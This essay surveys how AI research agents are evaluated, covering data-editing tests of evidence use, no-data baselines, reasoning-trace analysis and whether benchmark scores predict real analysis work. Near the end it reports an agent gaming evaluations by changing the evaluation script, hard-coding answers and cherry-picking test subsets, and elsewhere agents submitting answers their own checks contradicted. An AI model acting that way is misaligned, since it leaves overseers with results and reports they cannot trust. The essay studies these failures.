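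The weights favor claims that are well documented but poorly tested. A new, fully traceable claim would score 55 of the 100 points even if the agent had run no robustness checks and considered no other explanation. Yang and colleagues haven't yet compared their judge with human experts. That comparison would need to include cases of selective reporting, since the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study approved most of the opposing conclusions when they saw only the final analyses. A judge could detect selective reporting more easily if the harness automatically saved every analysis the agent tried, including those it left out of its report.

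## Whether a correct answer came from the evidence

Even when every competent analyst would give the same answer, an agent can reach it without analysing the data. It may remember the answer, rule out the alternatives, or use an unsound method that happens to produce the right value. These approaches are likely to fail when the data contain something new, which is usually what a laboratory hopes for when it collects data.

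### Recall, elimination and unsound methods

*Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents BAISBench, which uses single-cell data, a record of how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. In one part, agents label the cell types in 15 datasets. In the other, they answer 193 multiple-choice questions about the findings of 41 published studies. GPT-4o read each paper and turned five of its conclusions into questions, which a human expert reviewed and revised. The agent gets the study's data and a short background. It earns one point for a correct answer, or half a point if it picks only some of the correct options and no wrong ones.

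One question asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. An agent can use the data to find which is most specific to endothelial cells. It can also remember that PECAM1 is a standard marker for them, or recognise the other three as markers of other cells. In each case it will answer PECAM1 and score the point.

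An unsound method can also earn full marks, as when the *FEABench* agent got credit for COMSOL's default temperature. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied this in exam-style problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct solution a "hack" if, at the step the problem is meant to test, the model guesses, searches numerically or generalises from a few cases instead of deriving the answer. They reported that between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct answers were hacks. As a share of all solutions, right or wrong, hacks rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest set.

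These rates come from the judgments of a panel of models. Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the hacks experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of sound solutions. That reasoning works only where hacks are common. If 10% of solutions were hacks, a panel with those error rates would flag about 21%. The panel's false-alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where it flagged almost nothing, but the reported rates for the strongest models could still be too high.

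An unintended method can still be sound. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem is meant to test. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. The shortcut matters if the score is supposed to measure skill in number theory, but someone who only needs the primes can rely on the answer.

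Many of the other hacks did leave the answer unsupported. When Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

### Asking the question without the data

The simplest check on a data-analysis benchmark is a no-data baseline, in which the model gets the questions but not the files. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 53.37% of BAISBench's questions this way, and 34.69% of the questions in the paper's own single-cell benchmark. Random guessing among four options with one right answer would score 25%.

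In October 2026, Zhang and Li found a much higher baseline on 18 selected BAISBench questions. Three Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it. The models still scored 78% when the researchers also removed the background text, so most of the information they needed was in their training or in the question.

The data therefore added only 12 percentage points to the score. The agents may have used the data on more than 12% of the questions, since an agent that already knows an answer can still analyse the files and base its conclusion on them. A no-data baseline can show that a benchmark is easy to answer from memory, but not whether an agent relied on memory or the data in a particular run.

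### Editing the evidence

Zhang and Li's main test changes the data and checks whether the answer changes too. For the PECAM1 question, it works like this:

1. Before running any agents, they choose a reference statistic that determines which answer the data support. Here it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value.
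2. They make three edited versions of the data. The first preserves the evidence and only shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames identifiers. The second withdraws the evidence by deleting PECAM1. The third reverses it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so that the data now support PAX7.
3. They recalculate the statistic on every version to verify that the edit had the intended effect.
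4. They save all versions, including the original, with the same program. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name hidden inside a compressed file.
5. They run the same agent on each version with the same prompt, in a fresh workspace without internet access. The agent gives its answer and also states whether the data support it.

The resulting measure is evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), the share of runs that meet three conditions: the agent is right on the original data, it reacts when the evidence disappears, and it follows the evidence when it is reversed. In symbols,

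EGA = P[*a*(*E*) = *c* and (*a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*) or flag(*W*)) and *a*(*R*) = *c*′]

Here *E*, *W* and *R* are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The agent's answer is *a*, the reference answer is *c*, and the answer that the reversed data support is *c*′. The term flag(*W*) means the agent says the withdrawn data don't support an answer.

All 16 runs on the PECAM1 question were correct on the original data, but they reacted differently to the edits:

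| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (all by Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, but flags the missing evidence | PAX7 | Grounded in the evidence |
| 2 (both by GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1, no flag | PAX7 | Elimination |
| 11 (five different agents) | PECAM1, no flag | PECAM1 | Recall |

Accuracy is 16/16 (100%) and EGA is 3/16 (19%). The middle row suggests elimination because deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for that gene but leaves the evidence against the other three. Zhang and Li stress that these patterns of behaviour fit recall or elimination but are not direct observations of either.

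A single run on unedited data can't establish that an answer came from the evidence. Suppose two agents run the same code on the original file, see the same table and answer PECAM1, but only the first would have changed its answer if the file had supported PAX7 instead. Their records are identical, so a scorer who has only those records must give both agents the same mark. A record can sometimes show that an answer didn't come from the evidence, for instance if the agent never opened the file.

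### Results on 18 questions

These are Zhang and Li's results from October 2026, in per cent:

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (with Claude Sonnet 5) | 100 | not tested | 67 | 39 |

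The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% on accuracy but only 41% on EGA. Chance variation doesn't explain the gap, because the agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases, both on a rerun of the original data and on data that had only been shuffled and renamed.

The multiple-choice format partly explains why the agents kept the original answer after the evidence was withdrawn. The Claude agents said the evidence was missing in 35% of those runs, and in 84% of the runs where they said so, they chose the original answer anyway. They had to choose something, and PECAM1 is still the best guess when the gene is missing from the file. Zhang and Li then added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. With this option, the credit they earned for the original answer after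 the evidence was withdrawn fell from 77% to 31%.

When the evidence is reversed, the data support one of the options, so the format is a weaker explanation for keeping the original answer. The Claude agents chose the supported option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the six agents and the highest EGA. Part of its EGA lead came from cases where the evidence disappeared and it changed its answer without saying that anything was missing. The definition of EGA accepts this, so the highest score doesn't make Haiku 4.5 the best analyst. Under a stricter version that requires the agent to flag the missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

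To find out whether the agents couldn't analyse the reversed data or were overruling them, Zhang and Li hid the gene names. On ten questions about genes, they replaced every name with a meaningless code, both in the files and in the text. For the Claude agents, the results changed as follows:

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
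| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently do the analysis, since they followed the reversed evidence almost every time once they no longer recognised the genes. This is good evidence that prior knowledge had been competing with the data. It isn't conclusive, because hiding the names also removes other cues. In the main experiment, agents also followed reversed evidence at least as often in runs where they had known the answer without data (62%) as in the others (57%).

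Zhang and Li found only 22 questions among BAISBench's 193 that a single statistic could decide. They dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies for the test. Estimates from so few questions are imprecise. The 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence, for example, runs from 39% to 80%. The questions are also simple, and a typical run on the original data took 30 seconds. The 41% therefore can't be assumed to apply to the rest of BAISBench, let alone to study-length tasks like those in BixBench3.

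### When the data contradict known biology

A scientist might reasonably reject data that contradict well-established biology. In one test, Zhang and Li altered a data file so that the gene RHO, which makes the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, appeared most active in cone cells instead. Claude Sonnet 5 noted this, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods". The suspicion was justified, and most biologists would probably have shared it.

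Zhang and Li give three replies. First, in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so these runs don't show an agent weighing the data and rejecting them. Second, agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%) than reversals overall (61%). Third, the agents questioned only the data that contradicted the expected answer.

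The second reply is the strongest, because a biologist has no reason to assume a labelling error when one cell type is somewhat rarer than expected. The first is weaker than it sounds. When agents kept the original answer, they claimed that the data fully supported it in only 13% of runs, compared with 84% when they followed the reversal. Many agents therefore gave some warning, even if they didn't explain the problem. EGA treats an agent that openly disputes the data the same as one that silently ignores them, although open disagreement is much more useful to a scientist.

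The wording of some questions also favours the original answer. The PECAM1 question asks which marker "was used" in the study, and swapping two columns in a file doesn't change what the researchers used. A question about which gene best distinguishes the endothelial cells in the supplied data would be a fairer test.

Edits can also be too subtle to give a model reason for suspicion. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions about altered databases of football clubs, players and countries. The designers keep related fields consistent, replace names only with other valid names, and change numbers and dates slightly. For example, they might change a player's height by a small amount. In a similar test on tables, *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that models sometimes replaced a subtly altered value with the one they remembered.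 Giving them tools prevented most of these cases, though each set had only 20 relevant claims.

### What the scoring rewards

BAISBench gives a point for the original answer whatever the data contain, so it penalises an agent that follows reversed evidence. Two judge models tested by Zhang and Li usually favoured runs that didn't follow the reversed evidence, even though a judge can read the analysis. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the question, the original reference answer and a shortened record of each run, without saying that the data might have been edited. When comparing a run that followed the reversed evidence with one that didn't, Claude preferred the first only 12% of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 10% of the time.

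The judges received a reference answer that was wrong for the edited data. The four questions that Zhang and Li dropped show that this can also happen without editing, so the test is less unfair to the judges than it may seem. In one question, the gene in the reference answer is absent from the files. In another, a different option marks the cells more strongly than the reference answer does. An agent that relied on the data for this second question would lose the point, and a judge that relied on the reference answer would probably also mark the agent wrong.

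The judges did considerably better when their instructions also stated that matching the reference isn't enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. With this change, Opus 5.5 preferred the run that followed the evidence 83% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 73% of the time.

Zhang and Li also tested four problems from GeneBench-Pro, the OpenAI benchmark with generated data. Agents can recall little about generated data, and here they failed for a different reason. In one problem, the agent estimates how much the strength of a loop in folded DNA differs between two groups. The correct difference was 2.40, and Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87. When the researchers swapped the groups, the correct difference became −2.40, and Opus 5.5 estimated −1.87. It had followed the change in the evidence exactly, but both estimates were outside the tolerance, so it scored zero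 twice. An agent that ignored the swap would have received the same score.

Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed in the right way in 53% of cases. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so much of the inconsistency was probably ordinary variation between runs. When agents can't rely on memory, imprecise analysis seems to be the main limit. This finding is tentative because there were only four problems.

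### Evidence in the record of an agent's steps

Editing data by hand is slow, so other researchers look for signs of poor reasoning in the record of what an agent wrote and did. The largest such study is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026). Its framework, Corral, has tasks in eight fields, ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The study covers more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, with each model tested in two simple harnesses.

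They analysed the reasoning in a sample of 626 of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement or similar, and linked steps wherever one explicitly informed another. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected evidence that it never used. It revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and tested a hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%.

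One serious failure of this kind came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote that the candidate must be wrong, then submitted it anyway on the grounds that simulations are only approximate.

The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent gathers 20 results and has an independent 5% chance of leaving each one unused, 64% of its runs will have unused evidence. Agents that gather more evidence will therefore tend to look worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and made the most tool calls, yet it had unused evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Unused evidence was also more common in routine workflows (82%)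 than in tasks that require testing hypotheses (60%), perhaps because routine workflows produce many irrelevant outputs, such as lists of files.

The labelling may exaggerate the problem too. The labelling model was instructed to leave out any link it was uncertain about, and a missing link makes evidence count as unused. Three experts reviewed the labels for 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them, but they seem to have checked the links the model had drawn rather than looked for ones it had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled some of its own work.

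Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. They estimated each model's reasoning ability in each field from separate test questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

These shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Their three models differed greatly in ability, while both harnesses were simple loops that differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. A study of three similar models in very different harnesses could find that the harness matters more, and in Harness-Bench the harness made a very large difference to one model. The Corral result is evidence that a small change in a harness's format won't fix a weak model, but it is weaker evidence that harnesses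 don't matter.

### Newer models and a known ground truth

Corral's models are now old, and its researchers had to infer from the text whether an agent had used its evidence. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) partly address both problems in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*. In November, they reported on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, in simulated networks of 20 invented genes. Each network has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and observe three outward traits. It names the fault, then proposes a way to restore the traits to normal. A program scores both answers against the simulator.

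On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits every time but named the right fault in only 55% of cases. An agent can often compensate for a fault by changing a different gene further down the chain. If the benchmark had checked only the repair, Opus 4.6 would have received a perfect score.

The researchers could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they knew which experiments would help distinguish the true fault from the other candidates. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, three experiments in a row contradicted the agent's suspicion of a gene called G008, but the agent ran 14 more experiments and still named it.

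This resembles the ignored evidence in Corral, but further tests point to a more specific weakness. Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of past sessions, with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and the result each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and the results each fault predicts | 88–100% |
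| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly when told what results each fault would produce. When they had to work this out themselves, the weakest did no better than chance at choosing between the two faults. They may therefore be failing to recognise contrary evidence rather than ignoring it.

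The 91% is too high an estimate of how often agents had enough evidence to solve the problem, because it counts any session with a result that rules out at least one rival to the true fault. In 15 of the 39 networks whose fault the agent could fully identify, no single experiment rules out all the rivals. Gogleva and colleagues report no human results, so we don't know how well a biologist would do with the same records. Models stronger than Opus 4.6 have since come out and may be better at working out what a hypothesis predicts.

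Other recent results fit this explanation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models update probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Models didn't do so without reasoning, but when the problem determined the correct probabilities, modern reasoning models calculated them exactly. They also stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of data. This suggests that updating a belief is no longer the difficult part, at least when the problem makes clear how likely each result is under each hypothesis.

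Agents still have trouble with longer and less structured investigations. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents that interpreted new evidence to fit their first hypothesis, and *InquiTree* (2026) reports that agents became less critical over a long series of research steps.

### Whether written steps show what drove the answer

All analysis of agents' records assumes that the text is related to how the agent reached its answer. One problem is that what agents write depends on what their harness requires. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with an ordinary planning harness spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating or revising a belief. With a harness that required explicit beliefs, the record linked every change of belief to a piece of evidence. The first agent may have changed its mind without writing it down, so Corral's finding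 that 71% of runs contain no update could partly reflect what the agents were instructed to write.

Written reasoning can influence an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave three small models a text that supported one answer and a piece of reasoning that supported another. Depending on the model and the type of conflict, the models followed the text 25 to 62 percentage points less often when they continued directly from the reasoning than when they answered in a separate call. An agent that writes down a wrong conclusion early might therefore stick to it even when the correct evidence is still available to it.

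But the text can also leave out something that mattered. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models' answers followed social biases that their written reasoning didn't mention, and adds that the records are usually too long for people to review. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives more favorable evidence, finding that a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to similar cases. But explanations that are informative in this way on average can still be misleading about a particular run.

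A laboratory can check whether a particular result came from its data by editing the data and running the agent again, instead of relying on the agent's account. If it swaps the labels of the treated and untreated samples, the estimated difference between the groups should change sign. Unlike benchmark scoring, this check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

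## Whether scores predict performance on real analysis work

A laboratory can check one result at a time by editing the data. But before it gives an agent a year's worth of analyses, it needs to predict whether an agent with a higher benchmark score will do better on the laboratory's own data, and how much checking the output will need.

### What evidence of prediction would look like

To test whether benchmark scores predict performance on real analysis work, researchers would first record the scores of a group of agents, each with a fixed model, harness and budget. Scientists would then give the same agents real analyses. People who didn't know the scores would judge the results by a separate criterion, such as the share of analyses that a scientist could use without correction, or the number of serious errors that an independent reanalysis uncovered. The researchers would then compare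 these results with the benchmark scores.

Recording the scores first prevents researchers from later picking whichever benchmark fits the results. The criterion has to be separate from the benchmark. If both relied on the same judge model, for example, they would agree partly because they shared its mistakes.

A benchmark may predict how agents rank without predicting how often they succeed. Single-step scores on CompMat-Bench, for example, predicted the ranking of models on whole workflows well, but not their success rates. The ranking is enough for a laboratory to choose between two agents, but it needs the success rate to decide how many hours to set aside for checking.

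### Why a real link can look weak

Suppose such a study found a correlation of only 0.5 between benchmark scores and real performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The true relationship could still be strong, because random error in either measurement weakens the correlation that researchers observe. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, known as attenuation, in 1904:

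*r*ₒ = *r*ₜ × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Here *r*ₜ is the true correlation, *r*ₒ is the observed one, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Reliability is the share of the measured variation between agents that reflects real differences rather than chance. With a true correlation of 0.8, a reliability of 0.8 for the benchmark and a reliability of 0.5 for the measurement of real work, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.51. Researchers who squared it would conclude that scores account for 26% of the variation in real performance, when the true figure is 64%.

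A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for measures of performance on real work, because each agent might handle only a few projects, some much easier than others, and experts often disagree about quality. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agreement among human reviewers averaged only 0.30.

By the same formula, giving each agent more real projects would raise the observed correlation more than improving the benchmark's reliability would. A perfectly reliable benchmark would raise the correlation only to 0.57. Four times as many real projects would raise it to 0.64, because the reliability of the project scores would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if the projects are comparable.

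Having few agents to compare makes matters worse. PaperBenchX tested ten agents and CompMat-Bench nine models. For an observed correlation of 0.51, the uncertainty would be roughly as follows:

| Number of agents | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.18 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.08 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

With ten agents, the researchers couldn't rule out that the scores have no relation to performance on real analysis work. The true uncertainty would be even greater because many of the agents are closely related, such as two models from one company in the same harness.

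A laboratory tends to consider only the leading agents, whose scores lie close together. Suppose the correlation between scores and real performance is 0.8 across all agents, and the leading group has half the spread in scores. If real performance varies around the trend by the same amount everywhere, the correlation within the leading group is about 0.55, even with perfect measurement. A benchmark can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones well and still be a poor guide to which of the top three to buy.

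### Predicting one set of test scenarios from another

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest in which 149 teams entered agents for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and hydraulic pumps. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on hidden scenarios. In the planning track, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, but the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the average public score. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45.

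The 20 teams in the planning track received only eight different public scores. Many entries were tied, so the 0.69 may understate the true link.

Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest uses new scenarios of the same kind. The next uses different equipment, so an agent ranked on chillers has to work on hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the request, for instance by renaming "Chiller 6", shifting the time window or adding irrelevant background.

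A correlation describes a whole group of agents, so it can't rank a single one. They therefore combine three quantities into a score for each agent:

PV = *αȲ* − *βσ* − *γQ*

*Ȳ* is the agent's average score on the original benchmark, *σ* is the standard deviation of its rank across the harder tests, and *Q* is the spread of its scores over individual scenarios. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* have not been set, and the choice can change which agent leads. Suppose *α* is 1 and *γ* is 0. Agent A averages 0.80 but ranks first, sixth and ninth on the three harder tests, while agent B averages 0.72 and ranks third, third and fourth. B overtakes A if *β* exceeds about 0.03.

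The proposal was untested when Patel and colleagues published it in June 2026. They ran no new experiments, and they present the formula as provisional. They would accept that ordinary leaderboards transfer well enough if rankings on the original benchmark and on the harder tests usually had a correlation of 0.85 or more. But noise in the scores lowers the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation, which makes this threshold too easy to miss. If the true correlation were 1 and both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.8, and noise alone would seem to confirm that rankings don't transfer.

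Even a successful trial would show only that some benchmark scenarios predict others. None of the three tests measures whether the agent's advice helped a maintenance engineer, which is what "predictive validity" normally means.

### The case for trusting the scores

There are good reasons to expect scores to predict performance on real work to some extent, even without a direct test. If a task comes from real work and the scorer applies the standard that practitioners use, the score measures a small sample of that work, and the reader has to assume much less to predict performance on the rest.

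Several recent benchmarks come close to this. For *PLE* (2026), practising engineers write tasks in fields such as civil and electrical engineering, phrased as requests that a colleague or client would send on an active job. Agents work with real engineering documents. The best agent in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6%.

*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) introduces STEMBench, a set of twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. STEMBench scores each problem with a measure that researchers in that field already use to compare published methods. One such measure is how much unwanted background a method removes while keeping a fixed share of the signal. Specialists would recognise a higher score on that measure as an improvement, at least on the withheld data.

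*OWE-Bench* (2026) scores engineering solutions by running them, simulating them or comparing shapes. It never uses a judge model, which removes one source of doubt about its scores. The final score comes from cases that the agent hasn't seen, sometimes under different operating conditions. A much lower score on these cases than in development would be a sign that the agent's solution doesn't transfer.

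The third reason is that different benchmarks often rank the same models highest. GPT-6 Astra came first on both PaperBenchX and Terminal-Bench-Science, which have different designers, tasks and scoring rules. This would be less likely if scores reflected only the quirks of each test.

Rankings of agents agree only partly across benchmarks. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Benchmarks also tend to share features that ordinary work lacks, such as complete instructions and a known endpoint. Agents that handle those features well will do well on all such benchmarks, so agreement between them would be weak evidence of how an agent would handle a vague request from a busy scientist. Expert ratings of realism, such as those for LifeSciBench, don't establish whether scores carry over to such requests.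 When designers select tasks by difficulty, a score is even harder to interpret as a success rate on real work.

### The case against

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that agents are already useful collaborators but deny that they can do natural science on their own. They think larger models and better harnesses won't be enough to change this. Much of their argument is about what benchmarks leave out.

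Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions inside a solid-state battery. An agent may predict very well which materials conduct ions, but the best conductor is useless if it breaks down where it touches the electrode, or if nobody can manufacture it in bulk. Scientists have to decide which of these problems is currently holding the field back, whereas a benchmark's designers make that decision before the agent starts.

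This is a strong objection to using scores as evidence of autonomous science, but it matters less to a laboratory that has its own question and wants help with the analysis.

Analysis also depends on unwritten knowledge. A chemist may know that a certain conductivity reading reflects the shape of the sample rather than the material, or that several groups have abandoned a promising family of compounds. Papers rarely record such things, and CompMat-Bench suggests that this is why agents missed warning signs in its tasks.

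Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained with unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. They take this as evidence of how much the published record omits. The result also suggests that a laboratory could help its agent by giving it records of past failures. A benchmark score obtained without such records might then underestimate the agent's performance in that laboratory, and overestimate it in one whose equipment has undocumented faults.

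Bisht and colleagues object that most scientific benchmarks measure the accuracy of single-turn predictions. This objection is partly out of date. It is true of the older question sets, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports a study's similar warning that top exam marks don't automatically make a model a good researcher. But agents on CompMat-Bench or PaperBenchX work through long computations and get results back as they go. The objection that agents' results are never tested against physical experiments still holds for nearly all current benchmarks. Bisht and colleagues also rely on Corral's finding that the harness hardly matters, which came from comparing two very similar harnesses.

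Tests of whether agents can reproduce published research show how much a forecast of real performance depends on what the benchmark's designers supply. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce the computational results of published papers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 100% on a corrected version of CORE-Bench's hard tasks, and the next four scored 97.4%. On PaperBenchX, which could also be described as testing whether AI can reproduce published research, GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced only 14% of papers.

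The CORE-Bench and PaperBenchX results are compatible because the benchmarks set different tasks. Even on the hard tasks, a CORE-Bench agent starts with the paper's original code and has to install the software and run it. A PaperBenchX agent has to build the model and then show that it supports the paper's claim. CORE-Bench also takes its papers from Code Ocean, a platform for sharing runnable code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours projects that were already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. A laboratory can't use either score to predict how well an agent would handle a former student's undocumented scripts.

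Faults in a benchmark can make scores too high or too low. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that CORE-Bench's easy and medium tasks often left the answer in plotting code or results files, where an agent could read it without doing the work. On other tasks, correct answers were marked wrong because the instructions didn't specify the number of digits. The team that corrected the hard tasks looked for both kinds of error, and the leading agents still reached the ceiling. Their scores on these tasks are therefore probably genuine, but the benchmark can no longer be used to predict which of them would do better on harder tasks.

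### Beating an expert's program

Xuan (2026), in *REE*, describes a new benchmark of 100 open-ended problems from active research in 23 fields. The agent gets a working program and up to 12 hours to improve it. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both were ahead within two hours.

A win required only a higher score on the hidden test cases. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026), Claude won by more than five points on 72 problems, so 14 of its wins were narrower. Each agent attempted each problem once, and a second attempt might reverse some of the narrow wins. The order of the two leaders is also uncertain. If they had different outcomes on 15 problems, for example, the split would be 10 to 5, and two equally good agents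 would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. The leaders are more clearly ahead of GLM-5.3, which won on 67 problems, and Grok 4.7, which won on 61.

The comparison is between an agent's program and an expert's finished program, not between an agent and an expert at work. The experts didn't get another 12 hours to improve their solutions, and some could presumably have raised their scores in that time.

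REE also requires a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly. The agent changes its program, checks whether the score on the development data goes up, and tries something else. A scientist who estimates a drug's effect from hospital records has no such score to show whether adjusting for age has brought the estimate closer to the truth. According to EconoTimes, the test also leaves out research that needs physical experiments, new data or human judgement of the results.

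The evidence that agents are skilled at this narrower kind of work is good, because other benchmarks have had similar results. On STEMBench, at least one of eight models had a higher average score than the expert on seven of the 12 problems, although choosing the best of eight models for each problem favors the models. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could improve the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4%.

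Xuan, and Zhong and colleagues, both examined how the agents got their results. REE's best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the gains came mainly from routine engineering, such as adjusting training settings or making a model larger. On a task about finding cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus replaced the existing detector with another well-known one, which raised accuracy from 16.5 to 30.4. This would be useful to a laboratory with an under-tuned model, but it isn't evidence that the agent understood Mars any better.

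In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks with the original researchers' code and data, exactly as released. The agent gamed the evaluation on five of them. Its methods included reporting results for a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose a model, changing the evaluation script and writing answers directly into the code.

The team then put a lot of effort into tidying the tasks. They fixed the data splits, hid the test data and had separate agents run the evaluation and check for misconduct, and these checks found no gaming. This makes the final scores more trustworthy as measurements, but a scientist's own files probably look more like those in the pilot. A laboratory might therefore see a good deal of gaming even though the final benchmark found none.

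Performance also looks very different when the goal isn't a single number. Lee and colleagues describe about half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* as exploratory. One is to find where a plasma theory stops matching detailed simulations, and another is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Before running anything, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on 86% of REE's problems, produced no valid paper there.

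The benchmark's all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the contrast. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which covers two case studies from July 2026, found a similar pattern without such a rule. The agents could do the engineering but misjudged what would be worth publishing and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working.

### The effect of the request

Benchmark tasks are carefully written, but a working engineer may describe a task in three sentences. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They collected eight projects that building engineers had already completed, such as forecasting how many people will occupy a building or calibrating a model of its heating.

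Each engineer first described the job as if giving it to a colleague. A language model then asked follow-up questions until seven things were clear, including the required files, the software and the scoring rules. Finally, the engineer added advice on how to do the work. Six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, worked from these three versions of the description in 414 total runs.

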